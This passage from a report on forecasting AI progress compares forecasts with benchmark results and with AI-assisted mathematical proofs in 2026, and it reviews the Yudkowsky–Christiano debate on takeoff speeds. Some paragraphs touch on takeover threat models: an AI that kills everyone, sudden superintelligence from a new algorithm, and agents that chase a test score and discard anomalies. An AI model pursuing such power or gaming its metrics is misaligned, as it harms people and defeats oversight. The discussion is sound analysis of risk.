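| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

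Faster progress in language models makes all four outcomes more likely, so the table is closer to one test of the superforecasters than to four. Multiplying their four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, which overstates how badly they did because it treats the questions as independent.

Reasoning models, a new method that appeared two years after the tournament, explain part of the superforecasters' error on the Olympiad. But these models put the Epoch Capabilities Index only about one year ahead of its trend. That accounts for little of the error unless the superforecasters thought a gold medal was far more likely in 2026 than in 2025. Most of the error probably came from expecting ordinary progress to be slower than it was.

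The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median expert had forecast 600,000 and the median superforecaster 320,000.

Across all 38 questions, individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, which favours simple rules.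 The questions also covered subjects other than AI, so the comparison does not show that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better on AI when they had to look only one year ahead. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

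| Question | Value in the original survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, small software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
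| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. The organisers updated the survey's reference figures a few weeks after the survey opened, and by then OpenAI's o3 had already raised the score to 24 per cent.

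The Cybench miss can be explained without a new method. Some forecasters argued that the tasks were hard, and they did not extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-Bench Verified, forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred, partly because they expected scores to climb quickly to the benchmark's practical ceiling of about 90 per cent.

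Extending the trend would still have produced too low a revenue forecast. The starting figure was out of date, and the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each year, so even with the right starting figure they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

The respondents also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI attributes the low figure mainly to doubts that models could give non-experts meaningful help.

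Most respondents followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That optimism does not seem to explain their accuracy, because respondents who gave later dates were about as accurate.

### The expert panel in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 wave. Panelists forecast the longest METR time horizon that any AI agent would reach by the end of the year, at an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos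 model.

Extrapolating METR's published trends gives a rough comparison, although those trends are for the 50 per cent horizon. The survey opened 255 days before the end of the year. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did under METR's older trend, it grows from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by 31 December, which equals the experts' median. With the more recent doubling time of 129 days, a trend already visible at the time of the survey, it reaches 5.9 hours.

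The discount was larger for later dates. The median expert expected an 80 per cent success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Even the seven-month trend reaches eight hours in September 2027. The Mythos result doubled the record, which equals about four and a half months of progress at the faster rate, so forecasters did not need to foresee a discontinuity to predict it.

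Panelists have raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the rating from experts who took part both times rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the rating from superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89. In the summer 2026 wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists answered questions about outcomes such as life expectancy, which will take much longer to score.

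### Two benchmarks that started near zero

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

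A new benchmark has no past trend, and a straight line through its first few scores is a poor substitute. If ability rose steadily between October 2025 and November 2026, and scores followed the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, the Remote Labor Index would have gone from 2.5 per cent to 5.5, 12, 24 and 41 per cent at equal intervals of just over three months. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two scores would have predicted about 15 per cent for November 2026.

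Real progress was less even. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 21 per cent, and Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high. On the S-shaped curve, a rise from 21 to 41 per cent takes the same gain in ability as a rise from 2.5 to about 6 per cent, and few people would call the smaller rise a jump.

The curve does not rule out a new method. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, partway through both periods, so the 2025 trend may not explain the whole rise. The benchmark scores alone are not enough to separate the effect of a new method from that of the trend.

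### The first Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, the median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put the chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve one, at 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040.

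OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems, on 8 September 2026. Its agents proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid motion can "blow up" rather than always staying finite (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

The experts' figure for 2030 is close to a simple base rate. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year, which in a Poisson process gives a 19 per cent chance of another by the end of 2030. But that rate comes from people working without AI. Many of the more pessimistic panelists cited this history, while the optimists mostly ignored it or argued that AI had changed the situation. Some pessimists also pointed out that AI solved under 10 per cent of Tier 4 problems, but that figure was out of date within a year.

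Optimists relied heavily on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were within "a year or year and a half" of solving one of the problems. OpenAI announced its solution about two months after that period ended. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said that people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

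The superforecaster Dan Mayland explains his estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 40 per cent for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because of Hassabis's statement. He gave only 2 per cent for 2027 because he read the question as requiring recognition by the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. On his reading, the 2 per cent forecast will score very well even though AI solved a problem in 2026.

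Forecasters seem to have missed the Navier-Stokes result more because they gave too little weight to a trend than because the discovery came without warning. A leading company had announced the goal 20 months earlier, and OpenAI put substantial resources into it. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

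### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives.

The closest earlier forecast is Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, which covers a longer list of problems. In autumn 2025, traders gave AI an 18 per cent chance of solving at least one of them before 2027. By spring 2026, they had raised this to 29 per cent.

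Signs of rapid progress then accumulated. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points, which Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of a Unique Games proof spread before the release, and that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own.

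Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. This is a surprise in mathematics, but it does not show that OpenAI had found a new way to build AI.

Costs give a little more evidence on that question. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got results on 9 per cent of them. They estimate very roughly that each successful attempt used $100 to $1,000 of computation. If failed attempts cost the same, each result cost about eleven times as much, or around $1,000 to $11,000. That is still far less than the Navier-Stokes solution cost, though most of the problems were probably easier. OpenAI apparently no longer needed thousands of agents per problem, which suggests a better model and not just a bigger budget. The improvement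 could have come from a new training method or from further scaling of known ones.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

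Many people had forecast the date of a proof, including users of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. A list beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021) shows their mid-2025 estimate. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the later Metaculus figures, and Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) gives the estimate by the mathematician Terence Tao.

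| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 65 Metaculus users | April 2044 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus users | The 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | 2050 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus users | 2035 |

The mid-2025 forecast was not absurd. If each year had the same chance, its median of April 2044 implies about a 5 per cent chance of a proof by 20 November 2026, and events that unlikely do happen. The last forecast is harder to defend. Its median of 2035 implies about 8 per cent a year, but when it was made, AI had already solved a Millennium Prize Problem and made progress on this one.

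The Riemann hypothesis is that the infinitely many zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all lie on a single line. In summer 2026, Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reported that Claude had given up on a full proof but had raised the share known to lie on the line from at least 41.6 to at least 67.2 per cent. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that by October AI had proved that none of the other zeros is more than 3/8 away from the line. The night before the announcement, someone asked him whether a full proof was still several years away, and he advised against being sure of such things.

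Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the true expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. He also shows a forecast by Claude, which gave a 0.05 per cent chance of success within a 40-day window. Claude later concluded that its biggest error was not suspecting that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

Alpöge's timeline starts with a mathematical result that OpenAI published on 6 October and ends with his proof on 16 November. He combined two ideas, one of which he calls "new and shocking". Nobody in September could have predicted the route to the proof by extrapolating a trend. But AI's growing ability to produce such ideas was already visible, and most forecasters gave it too little weight.

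### How far the tests can be trusted

Two companies produced the proofs of autumn 2026 within three months, so one rapid improvement in AI mathematics could account for all of them. The proofs also attract attention because AI succeeded. Forecasters who expected nothing to happen were sometimes right. For example, Metaculus users answering *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave only a 0.8 per cent chance of a solution before July 2025. In spring 2026, traders in Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* gave a 3 per cent chance, which was right only because another company proved the hypothesis first.

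Prediction markets with few traders are noisy. Manifold traders gave AI a 31 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem from 2025 to 2029 in *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and a 55 per cent chance in a nearly identical question. In the autumn 2025 market on 129 conjectures, the chance was 17 per cent before 2026 and 18 per cent before 2027, which left only 1 per cent for all of 2026.

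Scores near a benchmark's maximum can also hide how wrong a forecast was. A forecaster who expected 95 per cent on Tier 4 looks accurate even if AI's abilities far exceed what the test can measure.

Most scored forecasts also cover only one to three years. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

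Forecasters may now be overcorrecting. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, traders on one market raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5 per cent to over 50 per cent. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz thought 5 per cent was too low but the jump was an overreaction. He also thought the traders' 16 per cent estimate for a verified solution by the end of 2026 was too high.

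## Arguments over whether one discovery could break AI trends

Most forecasters who missed the proofs of 2026 gave too little weight to a trend they could already see. Some writers on AI worry about the opposite mistake of relying too much on a trend that a discovery could break. They are mainly concerned with how much warning people would get before someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.

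### Experts shortly before a breakthrough

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that even the people closest to a breakthrough often think it is decades away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he ran the first one. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because not knowing how to do something feels the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. People outside the leading project know less than its members, so they get even less warning.

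He also doubted that confident long-range forecasts about AI rested on any model. At a conference where several leading researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. Only two answered. One said that programs would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 to 60 per cent. The prediction was only narrowly right, as *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi et al., 2019) reported about 90 per cent soon after the two years ended.

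People repeat Wright's remark only because he was wrong, so stories like his can't show how often experts are wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that other people said "fifty years" and were right. A commenter on his essay adds that a breakthrough can come without warning even when the forecast was good. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect, before each roll, to need 20 more on average, even if the next roll turns out to be the last. A Poisson process has the same property, so breakthroughs that arrived this way would surprise even a perfect forecaster.

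### How physicists reached fission

Yudkowsky compares AI researchers who dwell on the difficulty of their work with Ernest Rutherford, who he says dismissed net energy from fission as "moonshine" in 1933. But nobody knew about fission then. Rutherford was talking about firing particles at atoms, and he was right about that method, which used far more energy than it released.

*The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (Rhodes, 1986) describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a report of Rutherford's speech and soon thought of a chain reaction. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each neutron would lead to more. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 but searched for years without finding an element that would work. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, to suggest withdrawing it.

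That same week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were puzzling over a substance they had made by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They had thought it was radium, but it behaved like barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium's. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled to Sweden. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York, including Szilard's, had found that fission also releases spare neutrons.

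A forecaster could hardly have predicted when the Berlin result would come. Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without realising it, and when the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, few physicists took her seriously. After the accidental discovery, the next steps were much clearer. The first reactor took almost four more years and the bomb six and a half. Most of the work was planned, although wartime secrecy hid it from the public. Informed physicists therefore had several years' warning of the jump in explosive power.

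Fermi's forecast also looks better in context. According to Rhodes, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi had given a reasonable probability but used words that made it sound negligible.

### A new kind of AI on one graphics chip

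*Foom and Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a discovery that would give far less warning. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks today's language models will never become AGI and expects it to come from a different learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's. His main evidence is that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a fairly uniform structure, yet people have used it to invent farming and rockets, which evolution did not select for. He infers that a fairly simple method of general learning exists and that nobody has found it yet.

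He guesses that such a system could train from scratch on about one gaming GPU, using a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might then take zero to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. At the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a thousandfold saving takes just under four years, so a saving of that size would break the trend only if it came with a leap in ability.

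One objection is that with so much money at stake, someone would have found the method already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in potentially very profitable technologies are rare, but lists a few, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which had carried a million-dollar prize for years without anyone proving it. The November 2026 proof doesn't undermine that point, because it came years after the prize was offered. But a language model helped to find the proof, and Byrnes had expected such models to remain research aids comparable to a search engine. His forecast that people would find the next kind of AI without much help from the current kind now looks weaker.

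A commenter on his post argues that a new method would still arrive in a weak form first. Early versions would be inefficient and need a large cluster. Somebody would have used a cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The commenter's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The program probably needed 30 to 300 times more computation to get from a skilled human's level to one far above the best players.

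How long it takes to increase a method's training computation 30- to 300-fold depends on how much the method uses at first. If it already needs the largest clusters, the increase takes about two and a half to four years at the recent growth rate of 4.1-fold per year. If it starts on a handful of GPUs, a company that owns a big cluster could supply the increase at once. Byrnes and his critic therefore mostly disagree about how much computation the first useful version would need.

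Another commenter argues that evolution proceeds by small steps, so the brain must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. The reply is that researchers who copy a finished design might not see those steps. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in, even though engineers developed it from simpler engines that worked.

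### Pictures that nobody aimed for

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman give a more general reason to expect surprises. They argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble the goal, so people who aim straight at it overlook them. For instance, vacuum tubes made early electronic computers possible, but their inventors were not trying to build a computer.

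Much of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed a set of images, a visitor picked the ones they liked, and a program produced slightly altered copies to choose from. Visitors could also continue from pictures that others had saved. Stanley bred a car from a picture of an alien face after its eyes began to look like wheels, though he could not have chosen the face as a step towards a car.

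In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) had a program try to re-breed finished Picbreeder images, rewarding each step for its resemblance to the target. It usually failed on the more complex images. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested a similar idea with a simulated robot in a maze full of dead ends. Rewarding the robot for getting closer to the exit produced a solution in 3 of 40 runs, while rewarding it only for ending up somewhere new produced a solution in 39 of 40.

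These experiments show that a poor measure of progress can mislead a search, but they are weaker evidence about science. The maze's designers put the dead ends where a robot heading for the exit would get stuck. The Picbreeder targets were images that people had already found by luck, and a program that fails to recreate a particular car might still be able to draw a different one. Research teams can also change their measure of progress when they get stuck, which the program could not do.

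AI's history partly supports the argument. The advances that mainly raised capability were planned, but AlexNet ran on chips that Nvidia had designed for graphics. Stanley and Lehman accept that aiming at a goal works when the goal is modest and the necessary steps are already in place. Forecasters disagree about whether AGI is that close, so the argument can't settle when AGI will arrive. If several steps are missing, AGI could arrive late because everyone is aiming at it, or suddenly because a project with another purpose supplies a missing step.

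### Christiano's case for a weaker version first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made the best-known case for expecting AI trends to hold in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, so people would notice AI's effects well before output doubled in a year.

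Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay at length. Christiano's reasoning is mainly economic. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one that would already be worth a fortune. If it makes sense to spend a large sum on the powerful system, it made sense six months earlier to spend half as much on the weaker one. A new trick may transform one team's project, but it rarely gives a large lead over the best existing system, because competition has already led the top teams to find most of the easy improvements.

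Yudkowsky replies that having most of a technology doesn't bring most of its effects. No cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but haven't travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also expects regulation to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. He thinks growth will stay near its trend until an AI kills everyone, so people couldn't see it coming from economic figures.

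Yudkowsky's clearest example of a threshold is the nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, 1,000 neutrons fall to about 370 after 1,000 generations and practically none after 10,000. If the factor is 1.001, they grow to about 2,700 after 1,000 generations and 22 million after 10,000. A tiny change in the reactor can therefore turn decline into rapid growth, and Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold.

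Yet Fermi's team saw that line coming. Below the threshold, each neutron from a steady source leads to a total of

1 / (1 − k)

neutrons, where k is the factor per generation. The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The team measured the neutrons as the pile grew, extrapolated, and correctly predicted when it would sustain itself. In the first run k reached about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes, slowly enough to control. Anyone who had tracked only useful power would have seen nothing at all until then. The example supports Yudkowsky if AI has a threshold and nobody knows which quantity to measure, and it supports Christiano if someone does.

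Christiano responds to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers select for it at every step. Yudkowsky counters that a small evolutionary change still produced very general ability, so such changes must be possible. Both points seem right. The human case shows that a leap can happen, but it gives little evidence of how often leaps happen when thousands of engineers are looking for every small gain.

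Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional at Go in 2016. Yudkowsky thinks it broke the trend with little new technology. Christiano estimates that the jump was equal to a few years of progress, and attributes it to a large laboratory investing in a field where individual programmers had set the records. He expects far more money to go into AGI well in advance, which would leave less room for a newcomer to leap ahead. He says he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research ever jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year.

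Christiano expects fast progress. He thinks AI might double the speed of AI research in a year, then again in six months and again in three. If that pattern continued, five doublings would take just over 23 months and make research 32 times as fast. The dispute is over whether people would see the early doublings, and he is not certain they would. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

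### Reasons to expect a jump near human level

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a jump in AI progress and found none strong enough to raise the chance of one far above the low rate for technology in general. Its answer to the chimpanzee argument was close to Christiano's. It also responded to the idea that AGI depends on a single insight, arguing that few past technologies had depended on one.

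Another argument is that AI's skills are uneven. In one version, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay supposes that human-level work takes three skills and that AI acquires them one at a time. By the time it gets the third, it will already be far better than people at the other two, so the complete system starts out well above human level. Christiano's reply to this kind of argument is that people fill in for the missing skill in the meantime. Joint output rises as the AI's part of the work improves, and removing the last person makes only a modest difference. His reply works for office tasks that people and AI can share, but less well where a person would slow everything down.

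The review predates GPT-3 and relies on judgement rather than new measurements. Rejecting an argument for a jump is not evidence against a jump, so forecasters are left with the low historical rate of large jumps, which may or may not apply to AI.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky took credit for past surprises without saying beforehand what he expected. They struggled to find a bet because Yudkowsky's confident predictions were about the very end of AI development. They eventually found one measurable event they disagreed about, whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave this a probability of 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent.

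Two AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. If no system had reached gold, the same person should have moved only slightly towards Christiano, by a ratio of 0.92 to 0.84.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems the two systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth, which neither solved, was much harder. The medal therefore supports Yudkowsky's expectation of faster progress, but not his view that progress comes in leaps.

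The evidence from revenue is similarly mixed. Christiano guessed in 2021 that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would earn under $10 million a year at first and that its revenue would then double annually. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew almost fivefold in 2025. AI became valuable before AGI, as he predicted, but revenue grew faster than he had guessed for Codex.

### How many ideas are missing

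Leading researchers still disagree about whether current methods are enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes several of them:

- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50 per cent.
- Ilya Sutskever, who helped to create AlexNet, says the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and that research now matters more again.
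- Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks scaling language models alone will never produce human-level AI. His new company is working on systems that learn how the world behaves.
- David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning, is betting on systems that learn from their own experience instead of human data.

LeCun and Silver have each raised over a billion dollars for their companies, so they have a financial reason to think current AI is missing something. The money also matters to Christiano's argument, because if either of them succeeds, the discovery will have been planned and investors will have known about the project for years. But each is spending far less than the companies that scale language models, and Christiano expects larger leaps in areas where people have spent less.

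Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that he would bet on finding a new architecture that is as big an improvement as the Transformer was over its predecessor, the LSTM. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats this as an admission that current methods won't reach AGI. Altman's quoted words don't imply that, because a better architecture can exist without being necessary for AGI.

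Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) estimates how soon such a discovery might come. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than x further years is

T / (T + x)

The Transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an advance of the same size is another nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/(9+3), or 75 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that the advance comes sooner. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, so an advance that big has a 25 per cent chance of coming within a little over five years.

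The rule uses only the time since the last big advance, so its result depends on what counts as a big advance. If reasoning models count, that time is about two years, and the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of another big advance within eight months. Alexander's estimate is more useful as a check on the assumption that a missing idea puts AGI decades away than as a forecast.

He also doubts that a new paradigm would break the trend. In the past, new methods have let scaling continue when older methods stopped benefiting from it, and the next may do the same when language models stop benefiting. Companies already have the computation to scale it up quickly. The reasoning models of 2024 fit this account fairly well, since the jump they caused was small. Byrnes would answer that they were still language models, and that his new algorithm would not need that scale.

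### When AI does the research

The historical rates all come from research done by people and may not apply to research done by AI. If discoveries depend on the amount of research rather than on elapsed time, AI that did ten years of research in one year would raise the yearly chance of a jump from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. But ordinary progress would also be ten times as fast, so jumps would be no more frequent relative to other progress.

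More experiments will produce more accidental discoveries only if someone follows up the odd results. If AI ran ten times as many experiments but pursued one anomaly in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the number of discoveries would stay the same. An agent told to raise a test score might discard an odd result, as an efficient manager might have thrown out Fleming's mould. But software can also monitor experiments that people have forgotten, as it did in one account of grokking's discovery.

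In the largest study of AI's effect on the range of science, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research as a whole covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22 per cent less. This is probably because AI tools work best where data is already plentiful, which draws scientists towards established problems.

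A 5 per cent narrowing is small compared with a threefold difference in output, so on these figures alone accidents could still become more common. But productive scientists may adopt AI sooner, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference, and more papers do not necessarily mean more experiments. Crowding also makes a lucky find less valuable, because it is more likely that a rival would soon have made it anyway.

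Most of the papers also predate AI agents that could do research themselves. The best-known results from such agents, the proofs of 2026, solved long-standing mathematical problems. They show that AI can speed up a planned search, but they are poor evidence about accidental discoveries, because OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to work on famous problems and publicise the solutions. The agents' logs would be better evidence, since they should also record odd results that nobody had asked for.

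## Combining trends and surprise discoveries in one forecast

A forecaster can allow for trend-breaking discoveries without deciding whether one will happen, by estimating how often they occur and how much each would affect progress. The calculations in this section are this report's own unless otherwise credited, and many of the inputs are only illustrative.

### From a share of advances to a chance per decade

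Suppose a field makes three major advances a decade and one in six begins with an accident, roughly the share in Krauss's sample. Accidental advances then arrive at a rate of 0.5 a decade. In a Poisson process, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39 per cent. Other inputs give very different answers:

| Major advances per decade | 8.3% accidental | One in six accidental | 25% accidental |
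|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| 3 | 22% | 39% | 53% |
| 10 | 56% | 81% | 92% |

The number of major advances matters at least as much as the share that were accidental, and it is harder to estimate. Counting only AlexNet, the Transformer and reasoning models gives two or three a decade for AI, while counting all twelve well-known advances since 2012 gives about nine.

Most accidental advances leave the measured quantity on its old path, so the chance that one will break the trend is lower than 39 per cent. If one in ten caused a jump, the rate would fall to 0.05 a decade and the chance to about 5 per cent, but nobody has measured that fraction. The calculation also ignores jumps from planned projects, which made up most of the jumps in AI Impacts' records. A forecaster who mainly cares about the trend should therefore start from the rate of all jumps, whatever their cause.

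### Jumps per year or per data point

The forecast chance of a large jump can differ a hundredfold depending on whether the base rate is per year or per data point. AI Impacts' investigation of historical trends found about 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, which gives a trend a 0.5 per cent chance of one in the next five years. The same jumps made up 1.4 per cent of new data points. If an AI benchmark gets ten new records a year, it will have fifty in five years, and the chance that at least one is a large jump is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51 per cent.

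The yearly rate of jumps and the rate per data point differ because the historical trends gained data slowly. Dividing one rate by the other suggests a new record about every 14 years, though this estimate is rough because each rate is an average over very different trends. The yearly rate applies to AI if the chance of a jump depends on elapsed time, while the rate per data point applies if every new record brings another chance of a jump.

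Neither assumption fits well. If companies released small updates every month instead of one big update a year, they would produce twelve times as many data points without making any more discoveries, so 51 per cent is probably far too high. The yearly rate could be too low, since AI now gets much more research in a year than bridge-building did.

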